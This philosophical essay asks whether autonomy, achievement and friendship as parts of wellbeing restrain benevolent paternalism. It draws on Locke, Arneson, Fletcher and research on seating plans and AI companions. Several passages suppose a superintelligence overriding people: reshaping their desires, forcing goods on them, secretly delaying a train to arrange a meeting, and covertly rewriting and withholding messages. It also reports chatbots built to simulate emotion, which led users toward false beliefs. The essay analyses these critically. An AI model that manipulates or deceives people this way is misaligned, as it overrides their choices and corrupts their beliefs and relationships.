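# Autonomy and achievement as parts of wellbeing, and whether they limit benevolent interference

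## What is an objective-list theory of wellbeing?

Wellbeing, which philosophers also call welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It differs from how virtuous a person is and how much good they do for others, since wicked people sometimes prosper. It also differs from things like money and medicine, which are good for people only because of what they bring. A theory of wellbeing is an account of what is good for someone in itself.

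An objective-list theory of wellbeing holds that several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are typical entries. Objective-list theories are one of the three families into which philosophers have mostly sorted theories of wellbeing since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The other two are hedonism, which holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theories, which hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they never find out.

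If some things can be good for people who do not want them, as objective-list theories hold, then someone who knows what those things are may seem to have a reason to impose them. But some items on the list seem impossible to impose.

### Three theories and one life

Vera, an imaginary amateur astronomer, wants above all to discover a comet. After searching for thirty years, she finds a smudge on a photograph, concludes that it is her comet, and lives ten more happy years believing this. The smudge was a flaw in the film, but nobody ever tells her. Along the way she has learned a great deal about the sky and made two close friends. She is fond of them, but would have traded both for the comet without much thought. Her case resembles one in *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker 2015), in which an amateur sleuth dies wrongly believing that she has explained a child's disappearance.

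A hedonist rates Vera's life highly because it felt splendid to her. A desire theorist points out that there was no comet, so the desire that organized her life went unfulfilled. On any version of the theory that gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, hers went badly, however it felt. A list theorist finds pleasure, real knowledge, friendship and a life she directed herself, but no discovery. The friendships count even though she thought little of them. Her life therefore rates somewhere in the middle, but exactly where depends on how much each item weighs, and list theorists seldom give the weights. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, notes that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about how much a piece of knowledge is worth compared with an amount of freedom.

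### Why philosophers turn to lists

The usual argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. Suppose a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You would not know you were on it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. He wrote that people want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and that "plugging into an experience machine limits us to a man-made reality". If he is right, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

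Some hedonists attribute the reluctance to enter the machine to status quo bias, since people who imagine that they are already in it are much more willing to stay. Others say that believing novels and friendships are valuable apart from the pleasure they give is useful even if false, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the example. The warning is fair, because the example persuades people who share Nozick's reaction but gives others little reason to change their minds.

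The experience machine doesn't lead straight to an objective list either, because a desire theorist can explain what is wrong with it. You want to write a great novel, and on the machine you have not written one. Desire theories have other problems, and philosophers have revised them several times in response. If only present desires count, a furious adolescent who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother is best off doing so. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires over a lifetime, you would be better off taking a drug Parfit imagines, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning that you can always satisfy. If desires about one's life as a whole take priority, an orphan raised in a monastery is best off remaining a monk, even if he chooses to because he cannot conceive of anything else.

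The natural reply to the monk case is to count only the desires of someone who knows the relevant facts. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who is fully informed about her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Her desire rests on no factual mistake, so an informed-desire theorist has to say that, if she is also free of neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this. Those who cannot accept it usually think the problem is what she wants, and once they say that some things are worth wanting and others are not, they are close to an objective-list theory.

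One objection to objective-list theories is that they can count things as good for people who do not value them. Heathwood describes a carpenter who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity completely hollow and is happy with his woodwork and softball. A theory with knowledge on its list seems to imply that his life would go at least a little better if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers respond with an endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless that person values it.

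### What is on the lists

Hooker decides whether a candidate good belongs on the list by imagining two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good, and asking which is better for the person living it. If the life with more of it seems better, and no other difference between the two explains why, the good goes on the list. He argues that autonomy passes this test because more autonomy need not bring more of any other good. People who run their own lives miss some pleasures and ruin some friendships, so we can imagine two lives equal in other goods and still prefer the one with more autonomy. The method relies on intuition, as do the arguments for the rival theories.

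Philosophers who use such methods reach lists that overlap a good deal. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and rejects the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives nearly the same five. *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (Griffin, 1998) lists happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations, and leaves the list open; Griffin's earlier work also treats autonomy as a good. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) differs most, because it leaves out autonomy and knowledge and includes self-respect and virtue.

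Richard Arneson began as a desire theorist and moved to an objective-list theory in the late 1990s. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a critical study of his views, his list includes autonomy and achievement. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025) discusses an example in which Arneson counts love as a benefit even to someone who does not value it. A dash in Arneson's row below means only that neither study places that good on his list.

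| | Autonomy | Achievement | Friendship or love | Knowledge | Health | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin | yes (earlier work) | yes | yes | yes | – | happiness |
| Rice | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | pleasure |
| Hooker | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | pleasure |
| Fletcher | – | yes | yes | – | – | happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Arneson | yes | yes | yes | – | – | success in one's important aims |
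| Reichlin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | aesthetic experience |

Reichlin says that friendship, knowledge and achievement feature in every list. Friendship and achievement do appear in every list compared here, but Fletcher's leaves out knowledge. Reichlin also counts health as good in itself, though it could be seen as only a means to other goods. He argues that nearly everyone wants health, and that people who never noticed their own see its value clearly when they lose it. The philosopher William Frankena likewise put "health and strength" near the top of a much longer list of things that people value for their own sake, which the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, reproduces as *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. Frankena's entry for achievement reads "power and experiences of achievement", which is odd wording because Nozick's machine provides experiences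 of achievement without the achievement itself.

### Paternalism, autonomy and sovereignty

On an objective-list theory, people can be wrong about what is good for them. But Fletcher points out that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may foist it on you. A theory of wellbeing only covers what is good for people, so we also need a moral principle to settle what anyone may do about it.

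The name for such interference is paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, gives three conditions. One person treats another paternalistically by doing something, or by failing to do it, when

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

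The definition covers much more than physical force. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis to spare a patient distress can meet all three conditions, even if the patient does not object or know about it.

Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not voluntary enough, while hard paternalism also overrides some that are informed and voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, stop him even then. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, calls the soft kind morally uncontroversial and the hard kind very controversial.

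Objective-list theories give some reason to question the view that only factual mistakes justify holding someone back. Dworkin contrasts a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float with a man who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous. The first man is wrong about a fact. A list theorist can say that the second is also wrong, about what is worth having, and may wonder why that mistake should not justify stopping him too.

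Autonomy is the obvious thing to set against this pressure, but Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003): the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. One of the two ideas that matter most for interference is autonomy as a good, which is leading one's life to a substantial extent on one's own terms. It is one component of wellbeing among others. According to Hooker, a person has this good to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her values, and she has thought those values over at least once. If Jack severely narrows Jill's options, or controls her choices by controlling her values, she lacks it.

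Sovereignty is a right to decide about one's own life, whether or not deciding makes that life go better. Suppose a man refuses an operation that would give him twenty more years of running his own affairs. Someone who cares about autonomy only as a good must consider whether the operation would leave him with more of it in the end, while someone who believes in sovereignty thinks his refusal is decisive. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the second position as an appeal to a right that paternalism violates regardless of its consequences.

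### The argument from agency-dependent goods

The argument that follows starts from wellbeing alone and the fact that some goods are agency-dependent, meaning that they exist only through a person's own choosing, doing or caring. Believers in personal sovereignty object that paternalists have no right to interfere, but this argument does not rely on that objection.

1. Wellbeing includes agency-dependent goods, such as autonomy, achievement and friendship.
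2. Force cannot produce agency-dependent goods.
3. An agent that maximizes wellbeing wants people to have these goods.
4. So an agent that maximizes wellbeing has a reason of its own not to use force.

The first premise does not depend on whose list is right. Even Fletcher's list, which omits autonomy, contains achievement and friendship, and Fletcher argues that attitudes are part of what these goods are, since to achieve something is to succeed at what one was aiming for. But the conclusion needs a further premise, because being unable to produce a good is not in itself an objection to using force. The argument has to add that force crowds out the goods it cannot produce, as it seems to when one person makes a decision that another would otherwise have made. The words "of its own" mean that the reason comes from the agent's own aim, so the agent would have it even if nobody had any rights.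 Dworkin mentions a stronger, related claim, that infringing people's autonomy cannot make them better off at all, just as some philosophers think that putting them in Nozick's machine cannot.

Applying the argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, is more revealing than applying it to a parent or a government. Assume that this AI knows the moral truth and acts on it. Much of the ordinary resistance to paternalism rests on the failings of whoever interferes. Arneson reports the common objection that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in practice, and his own case for restraint rests partly on the limited capacity of states. These objections would not apply to an agent that knew what was good for each person, cared about it and could bring it about. Such an agent might also be too powerful for anyone to restrain.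 It would then hold back only if the truth about what is good and right gave it reason to, and the numbered argument offers one account of how the truth about wellbeing could give it that reason. Whether anyone could build such a system, and whether there are moral truths for it to know, are separate questions.

The agent might get around the argument in four ways. It might accept that force takes away some of people's autonomy but use it anyway, because gains in other goods outweigh the loss. It might impose only deliverable goods, which a person can receive without choosing or doing anything, such as protection from a disease. It might reshape people's desires so that they willingly do what it would otherwise have had to force them to do. Or it might force no one, but help so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

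## Which goods cannot be given by force?

The premise that force cannot produce agency-dependent goods can mean two things. The causal claim is that force usually fails to produce them, as when parents order a bored child to be interested and seldom succeed. The constitutive claim is that whatever force produces would not be the same good. If I threaten you until you hand over your watch, you have not given me a present, even though the threat worked.

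Better methods might overcome a causal obstacle. Governments are bad at making people love poetry, but a superintelligence might be good at it. A constitutive obstacle would stop any agent, however capable, because something taken by force is not a gift. So the argument from agency-dependent goods needs the constitutive claim to restrain a superintelligence. John Locke's argument, the most famous one about what force can do to the mind, mixes the two claims.

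### Forced belief

Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in 1685, just after Louis XIV had withdrawn toleration from French Protestants, and it appeared in 1689. In the excerpts that make up *Understanding Can Not Be Compelled*, he argues that a government has only outward force, while true religion consists in "the inward persuasion of the mind". Penalties can change what people decide to do, but they cannot make people believe anything, because people cannot decide what to believe. In his introduction to Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), Mark Goldie compares using penalties to change beliefs with beating a schoolchild to persuade them that an equation is true.

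So far the claim is causal. Locke adds a constitutive claim, that nothing is acceptable to God without inward persuasion. A man who goes to church only to avoid a fine is not worshipping in the way that matters, even if he sings every hymn.

The Oxford churchman Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), granted that force cannot convince anyone, but argued that it could help "indirectly and at a distance". Most people, he thought, take their religion from their upbringing or from people they admire, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and then study only their own side of the controversy. Moderate penalties might make them listen to arguments they would otherwise have ignored, and those arguments could then convince them. Proast ruled out burning, maiming, confiscation and foul prisons, partly because such cruelty turns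 both victims and onlookers against the religion that uses it. He would allow only as much force as it ordinarily takes to make reasonable people weigh the matter carefully, and admitted that it was hard to say how much that was.

Proast rejected the constitutive claim too. He argued that a true religion is no less true because penalties drove someone to consider it, and that the convert's faith is no less acceptable to God, who himself drives people to obedience by afflicting them.

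Proast seems to me to have won the causal point, and many later readers agree with him. Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, calls Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron accepts that force can change beliefs indirectly, and adds that Locke's argument would not apply to a persecutor who had some other aim, such as keeping the peace. Locke had other arguments, and John William Tate holds that Locke abandoned this one when he answered Proast.

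The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three modern defenders of Locke who have fallen back on the constitutive claim. Susan Mendus compares coerced beliefs to those of a brainwashed person, who may state them sincerely even though they are not genuine. Paul Bou-Habib thinks Locke's real concern is sincere inquiry, which nobody can undertake merely because of a threat. Richard Vernon argues that we want to hold right beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not agree to a system in which force helps settle what we think.

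Suppose a man attends lectures only because the state will fine him if he stays away. He becomes interested around the third lecture and is convinced by the tenth. Nobody has brainwashed him, and by the end his inquiry is sincere. Vernon's worry applies if the state fines people for missing one side's lectures and bans the other side's, because force has then biased the evidence he hears. The worry is weaker if he hears both sides. This reduces the constitutive claim to the point that nobody else can find an argument convincing on his behalf, which does not rule out using force to make him attend.

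### The reluctant pianist

Much the same is true of achievement. Suppose Ines's parents make her practise the piano for an hour a day from the age of six. She hates it and cries most evenings. At fifteen she begins to practise without being told, and at thirty she plays Schubert beautifully and is glad she can. Her playing is an achievement because it is difficult and she succeeds at it through her own competent effort. Yet she would never have learned without her parents' threats.

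The constitutive claim holds here only in a narrow form. If Ines's parents had moved her fingers for her, or hidden a recording behind the curtain, the performance would not have been hers. But a performance she gives under threat can still be an achievement. If she wins a competition at ten because her parents will otherwise cancel her birthday party, she has still won it. Similarly, a conscript who defuses a bomb under orders has achieved something. People can achieve things they were forced to attempt, as long as they do the work themselves. Excessive help therefore threatens achievement more directly than force does, because the helper does the work instead.

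The philosopher Thomas Hurka goes further and argues that mild coercion can also supply the right motive, through habit. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, discusses Hurka's example of a philosopher who knows he should be reading philosophy but keeps watching television until his wife forces or tricks him into reading. He may later be grateful to her. Sládeček objects that a wife may do things the police may not, because state coercion needs a legitimacy that family pressure does not. That may well be right, but it is an objection to who applies the force, and the philosopher may still be better off for having read.

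We should be careful about drawing conclusions from Ines's story, because I chose it for its ending. Another child could practice for the same hour a day for ten years and never touch a piano again after leaving home. Parents cannot tell in advance which child they have, so they have a good reason to hold back, but a superintelligence that could tell would not have that reason.

### Must people value what is good for them?

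Ines came to value playing the piano. If she had gone on thinking it worthless, defenders of the endorsement constraint would say that playing well did not benefit her. The constraint extends the constitutive claim to every good. If it is true, even health and knowledge cannot benefit people who see no value in them.

Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism above) contrasted two views of how a life's parts make it good. On the additive view, achievements, experiences and relationships are good for a person in themselves, and endorsing them adds further value. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin favoured, no part of a life makes it better in itself unless the person endorses that part. He gave the example of a misanthrope who regards other people's love for him as worthless, and concluded that their love does not make the misanthrope's life better.

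The example supports Dworkin less than it seems to. The misanthrope does not love anyone back, so he has no friendships. A list theorist who rejects the endorsement constraint can therefore agree that the misanthrope lacks the good in question.

Will Kymlicka used the constraint to argue against political perfectionism, the view that a state may promote good ways of living and discourage worthless ones. He wrote that his life goes better only if he is leading it "from the inside, according to my beliefs about value". A policy that overrides citizens' beliefs about value to improve their lives would therefore defeat its own purpose.

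Hurka replied by distinguishing two versions of the constraint. On the strong version, an activity has no value for a person who does not endorse it. On the weak version, it only has less value than it would with endorsement. Suppose that an afternoon of studying music is worth 10 to a student who endorses it and that an afternoon of game shows is worth 3. If the weak version is true, studying might still be worth 6 to a student who sees no point in it, so making her study would raise the value of her afternoon from 3 to 6. If the strong version is true, making her study would lower the value from 3 to 0. Kymlicka's conclusion needs the strong version, which Hurka thinks is absurd.

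To illustrate the absurdity, Sládeček mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with their own extraordinary works. But these examples show only that the works are good. Someone who accepts the constraint can still say that producing them was not good for Kafka.

Arneson's best-known counterexample is meant to close this gap. Samantha writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless, because she has accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" without thinking about it. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, Arneson argues that such a poor reason cannot cancel the poem's value for her. He asks us to compare two lives that differ only in whether they include the poem, and expects most people to think the life with the poem is better for the person living it. He accepts that Samantha would be better off still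 if she valued the poem. He also suspects that the constraint appeals to people because they confuse the empirical claim that valuing a good usually helps us get it with the conceptual claim that we cannot have the good without valuing it.

In a second version of the case, Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted a Stoic view that emotional attachments make a life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, and she is equally detached from everything else of value in her life. She isn't miserable, because she gets plenty of satisfaction from other things. Arneson uses this case against a looser constraint, which requires only some positive attitude towards a good rather than full endorsement. Even this constraint implies that her relationship does nothing for her wellbeing, which he finds very hard to believe.

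If we accept Arneson's verdicts, a good can benefit a person who does not approve of it. I find the verdict about love more convincing than the one about the poem, because admiring the poem can easily lead us to assume that Samantha is better off. But in both cases Samantha lacks only a favourable opinion of what she has done and felt. She chose the words of her poem, and she loves her partner whatever her philosophy tells her about love, so neither case shows that force could have produced the good.

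James Griffin's version of the constraint starts from what you would want if you were fully informed. Perhaps you would want to study quantum physics. Griffin says that studying it benefits you only if you actually want to by the time you do it. A state therefore couldn't justify forcing you to study physics by appealing to desires you don't have, but it, or anyone else, could still get you to want to study it first. Arneson makes a similar point about coercion, which may push someone into a way of life that she comes to value. Ines's playing as an adult satisfies every version of the constraint.

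The constraint also does little to protect people from losing options. Hurka imagines ten activities ranked by value and a law that forbids only the worst. People can still choose and endorse any of the other nine. He adds that if the forbidden activity was worthless, endorsing it could not have given it value, so people lose nothing by the ban. Sládeček replies that they lose the pleasure they took in it, which is a fair point if pleasure is part of wellbeing.

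*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a compromise in which a good on the list benefits you unless you would reject it after sincere reflection, free of false information and distorted thinking. Indifference does not count as rejection, and neither does Samantha's silly theory. The study's example is a state that penalizes people for living outside nuclear families because it regards such families as the best form of intimacy. On this view, someone who has thought hard about intimacy and wants a different kind does not benefit from the policy. This test seems to me more plausible than one that requires approval. But it offers little protection against having health or basic education imposed on you, since by the study's own prediction nobody would reject those on reflection. And because the test concerns what you would say under better conditions, your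 actual refusal does not settle whether a good benefits you.

### Attitudes inside the goods

The endorsement constraint responds to a real worry that a theory might count something as good for a person even if it failed to engage him at all. Fletcher quotes Peter Railton, who called this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In response, Fletcher argues that all six goods on his list have favourable attitudes of some kind as necessary parts. For example, achievement requires an aim and friendship requires fondness.

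Fletcher distinguishes this from the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing is good for you unless you have a favourable attitude towards it. He needs only the claim that whether you have a certain good depends on your favourable attitudes. An ascetic might avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, but feel some anyway. Anyone who puts pleasure on the list of goods has to say that it is good for him, even though he wishes it would stop. Likewise, in the two Samantha cases, she aimed to write a poem and she loves her partner, so she has those goods whether or not she thinks them worth having.

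Fletcher's list leaves out health because it contains no favourable attitude: you can be healthy while asleep, or while caring nothing about your health. Knowledge doesn't obviously contain one either. Fletcher suggests that listing knowledge separately might count the same thing twice, because where it seems good for someone, the benefit may really be reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. That would explain why Heathwood's carpenter, who has no goal that organic chemistry would serve, gains nothing from it. But Fletcher offers this only as an example of how one might argue, and he says that he has not tested whether autonomy belongs on the list.

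If Fletcher is right about both, health and knowledge would be good only as means, and forcing them on people would benefit them only so far as it led to something else. This would protect people from interference less than it seems to, because a child who dies of measles at five will have no achievements or friendships. An agent that cared only about the goods on Fletcher's list would still have a strong reason to vaccinate her.

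A good can contain an attitude and still be easy to force on people. On one theory, for example, a pleasure is a sensation together with a desire for that sensation. A drug could cause both in someone who swallowed it unknowingly, without her choosing the pleasure or doing anything to achieve it. A good is hard to force on people only if it depends on attitudes or actions that must come from the person in the right way, such as an effort she makes herself or a judgement she reaches by thinking.

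### What each good requires

The premise that force cannot produce agency-dependent goods is therefore too strong. Other people cannot do a person's own part in these goods for her, but they can sometimes force her to do it. An agent that accepted this would have a reason not to take over people's projects, but a much weaker reason not to push people into starting them.

| Good | What the person must contribute | What force can still do | Kind |
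|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | choices that reflect her own considered values | remove obstacles and add options | agency-dependent |
| Achievement | an aim, competence and effort | make her train or keep going | agency-dependent |
| Virtue | concern for the right things, and action out of that concern | build habits from which concern may grow | agency-dependent |
| Friendship | affection for the other person | bring people together | agency-dependent |
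| Pleasure | at most, wanting the sensation while it lasts | cause it directly | deliverable |
| Knowledge | for simple facts, almost nothing; for difficult ideas, thought | present facts and require study | partly deliverable |
| Health | often nothing; sometimes exercise or a change of diet | prevent and treat disease | mostly deliverable |

Autonomy's place in the table depends partly on its definition. Arneson's autonomous person pursues and achieves goals she has adopted after reflecting on them, and nobody can do that reflecting for her. Joseph Raz's account requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. A state can supply many of the abilities and options, sometimes by force. Sládeček describes a community in which girls who seek higher education risk expulsion. The state widens their choices if it presses the community to change, but it overrides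 a choice already made if it punishes girls who know about university and have decided against it. A forced choice is never autonomous, though it may leave the person with more autonomy later, as a forced operation might.

Virtue and friendship depend on what people care about, which outsiders can control even less. Taxing a miser to feed the hungry does not by itself make him more generous. Years of compulsory giving might, if he comes to care about the people he helps, or might only make him resent them. Friendship requires two people to care about each other, so an outsider can bring them together, as colleges do with roommates, but cannot ensure that they become friends.

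Only some kinds of knowledge can be given by force. If someone rings a bell beside your ear, you know that it rang, whether you wanted to or not. But you know why a theorem is true only once you have followed the steps of its proof. Compulsory schooling involves both kinds of knowledge, since it puts facts in front of children and makes them do exercises in the hope that they will start to think.

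Health requires the least participation from the person who receives it. A doctor can vaccinate an unconscious patient, and the vaccine will protect him just as well as if he had asked for it, even if he never finds out that he had it. Locke wrote that nobody can be made rich or healthy against his will. He had in mind people who neglect themselves, and he was right that some of what keeps a person healthy, such as exercise, can't be done by anyone else.

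## Can friendship and love be arranged by others?

A friendship needs affection from two people, unlike an achievement, which needs one person's effort. Anyone who wants to arrange a friendship therefore has to win over both people. Outsiders often try, as when parents arrange playdates or relatives invite two single people to the same dinner. Whether they can succeed depends on what must be true of two people for them to count as friends.

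### What makes a relationship authentic

Almost every philosophical account makes mutual care a condition of friendship, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* entry. Friends care about each other for the other's own sake, so they are glad when the other does well and help without an ulterior motive. Unlike love, friendship can't be one-sided. Since colleagues may also wish each other well, philosophers usually also require shared activity and some kind of intimacy. Laurence Thomas thinks friends become intimate by telling each other things they would tell nobody else, which makes them vulnerable and so builds trust. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett reply that swapping secrets matters less than sharing what the friends care about.

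Friendship also seems to need true beliefs about the other person. On most accounts, we care about our friends partly for good qualities that we discover in them, and we can't discover a quality they don't have. If Paul is devoted to Quentin for his honesty, but Quentin has lied to him since the day they met, Paul's affection is based on a quality that Quentin lacks. Friends need to be right about whether the other person cares and about the qualities their affection is based on, but they can be wrong about plenty of other things, such as each other's age or taste in music.

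Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, whose story Weijers (2017) summarizes, makes both kinds of mistake. Two businessmen die equally happy, each believing that he had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of his community. The first man was right, but the second man's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours only pretended to care about him because he was useful to them, and his business partner was robbing the company. The two lives felt exactly the same, yet most people think the first man's was better.

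A list theorist can explain this by saying that the second man had no friends and that nobody loved him. A desire theorist can explain it too, as with the experience machine, if the man strongly wanted not to be deceived by other people, a desire Parfit uses as an example in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*. The two theories disagree only about a man who wouldn't mind the deception, because a list theorist can say that he is missing something too.

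*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that the example's structure makes it unreliable evidence about wellbeing. One reason for caution is that the story includes adultery and theft as well as false affection, which makes it hard to separate pity for a man whose partner is robbing him from a judgement about how well his life went. Suppose instead that there was no adultery or theft, and that his wife and children treated him kindly for forty years because a well-meaning government paid them to. He is much less pitiable, but he still seems to lack something that the other man had, and paying his family more would not provide it.

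It also matters where affection comes from. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the fairy king squeezes the juice of a flower onto Demetrius's eyelids, and Demetrius wakes up in love with Helena, who already loves him. They marry, and he never gets the antidote. They care about each other, and each may be right about what the other is like. But something is missing, because his love comes from the juice, which would have worked just as well with anyone else he happened to see first. Shakespeare softens this by making Demetrius a former suitor of Helena's, perhaps because the audience would be happier to think that some of the love was his own.

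### Threats, introductions and scripts

A threat can't even produce the feelings that the juice did. If a ruler orders his courtiers to love him, they will only act as if they do, and if they act well he will be deceived, like the businessman.

Introducing people is different. Suppose a superintelligence predicts that two strangers, Nadia and Tomas, would become close. It delays Nadia's train so that she takes the next one, where the only free seat is beside Tomas. They start talking, like each other, and are still friends twenty years later. They have a false belief about how they met, but none about each other. The trick made them meet, but they became friends because of Nadia's wit and Tomas's patience. Proast said much the same about penalties that make people listen to an argument.

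Now suppose the AI goes on steering them by rewriting Tomas's messages to make them funnier and holding back the ones Nadia sends when she is angry. Each of them grows fond of someone the AI has partly made up, as Roxane does in *Cyrano de Bergerac* when she loves Christian for letters that Cyrano wrote. One way to tell the two kinds of steering apart is to ask what Nadia would have reason to doubt if she found out. If she learned about the train, she might be furious with the AI but would have no reason to think less of Tomas, whereas learning about the messages would give her reason to doubt that she knew what he was like.

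| What the outsider does | Mutual care | True beliefs about each other | Affection free of threats and tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens people into acting like friends | no | no, if they act well | no |
| Causes affection with a drug | yes | possibly | no |
| Arranges a meeting, openly or secretly | if they take to each other | yes | yes |
| Secretly scripts what each says | yes, but for someone partly invented | no | no |

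A lot of ordinary help falls between the last two rows. An AI that reminds Tomas of Nadia's birthday doesn't make his present insincere. But if the AI also remembers what she likes, chooses the present and writes the card, she learns very little about Tomas from the present.

### Friends by seating plan

Real introductions work less reliably than the one on the train. In *Proximity can induce diverse friendships*, Rohrer, Keller and Elwert (2021) drew up random seating plans for 2,996 pupils at two-person desks in 182 classrooms across 40 Hungarian primary schools. Teachers kept to the plans for one term in mathematics, Hungarian literature and Hungarian grammar, a total of six to ten lessons a week. Afterwards each pupil named up to five best friends in the class, and the researchers counted a friendship only if both pupils named each other. Sharing a desk raised the chance of such a friendship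 from 15.3% to 22.3%.

These children already knew one another well, many of them since first grade, so seating them together did more than introduce strangers. The main analysis excluded the roughly one in ten pupils who named nobody. On the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the effect shrinks from seven percentage points to four, still clearly above zero. The experiment cannot show how many of the friendships were new, because sharing a desk may also have kept old ones from ending. A list of best friends also doesn't prove that two children care about each other for the right reasons. But the children were free to leave out their deskmates, and in more than three quarters of deskmate pairs, at least one child did.

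The effect was 13.1 percentage points for two boys, 9.3 for two girls, and only 2.3 for a boy and a girl. A planner who wanted as many friendships as possible would therefore seat boys with boys and girls with girls. Getting more varied friendships would mean accepting fewer of them.

Experiments with college students have had similar results. Rohrer and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers randomly assigned roommates, or seats at an introductory meeting for psychology students, and report that most such studies found more friendships between people placed close together. White students also became more positive in their attitudes and behaviour after colleges randomly assigned them a Black roommate. New students are easy to influence, though, because they know hardly anyone and need friends quickly.

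*Classroom Seat Proximity Predicts Friendship Formation* found that when children's seats changed, they tended to make friends with their new neighbours. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this, because the children already spent most of every day with the same fifteen or so classmates. The study suggests that sitting together gives children more occasions for the exchanges that friendships grow out of. A teacher can create those occasions by assigning seats, but the friendships still depend on the children talking to each other.

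### AI companions

A planner who found matchmaking too slow could instead give everyone an artificial friend. Millions of people already talk to chatbots for company, some of them on apps such as Replika and Character.AI that offer companions with distinct personalities. If a chatbot doesn't care about the person using it, they are not friends, however warm its messages are. A user who believes such a chatbot cares is deceived, like the businessman. One who knows it doesn't may still get comfort or amusement from it, but has not gained a friend.

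A chatbot's design can push people towards this mistake. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for instance by having it simulate emotion and claim experiences it had never had. At the end of the month, people who used the warmer versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by about five points on a hundred-point scale.

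A superintelligence that did care about people would remove the deception, but caring about everyone is not the same as being someone's friend. Railton (1984) imagines a husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs best. This is a decent answer, but Anne might still wish he had said something about her. A benevolent AI would be in John's position with billions of people. Most philosophers also think of friendship as a relationship between equals, although some make room for parents and children. Benevolence alone would therefore not make such an AI a friend, and whether it could be one remains open.

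Research on AI companions mostly measures loneliness, which is a feeling, so even if companions ended loneliness, that would not show that lonely people had gained friends. The research does show how good a substitute companions are. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the other person was a stranger, and that the companion did better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal.

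The relief doesn't seem to build up over weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to text another new student, chat with a supportive bot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The comparison slightly favoured the humans, because the pairs had briefly met face to face and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.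 Still, the researchers chose each pair at random, and the paired students were the most likely to keep up their routine after the study ended, which is more evidence that arranged contact can last.

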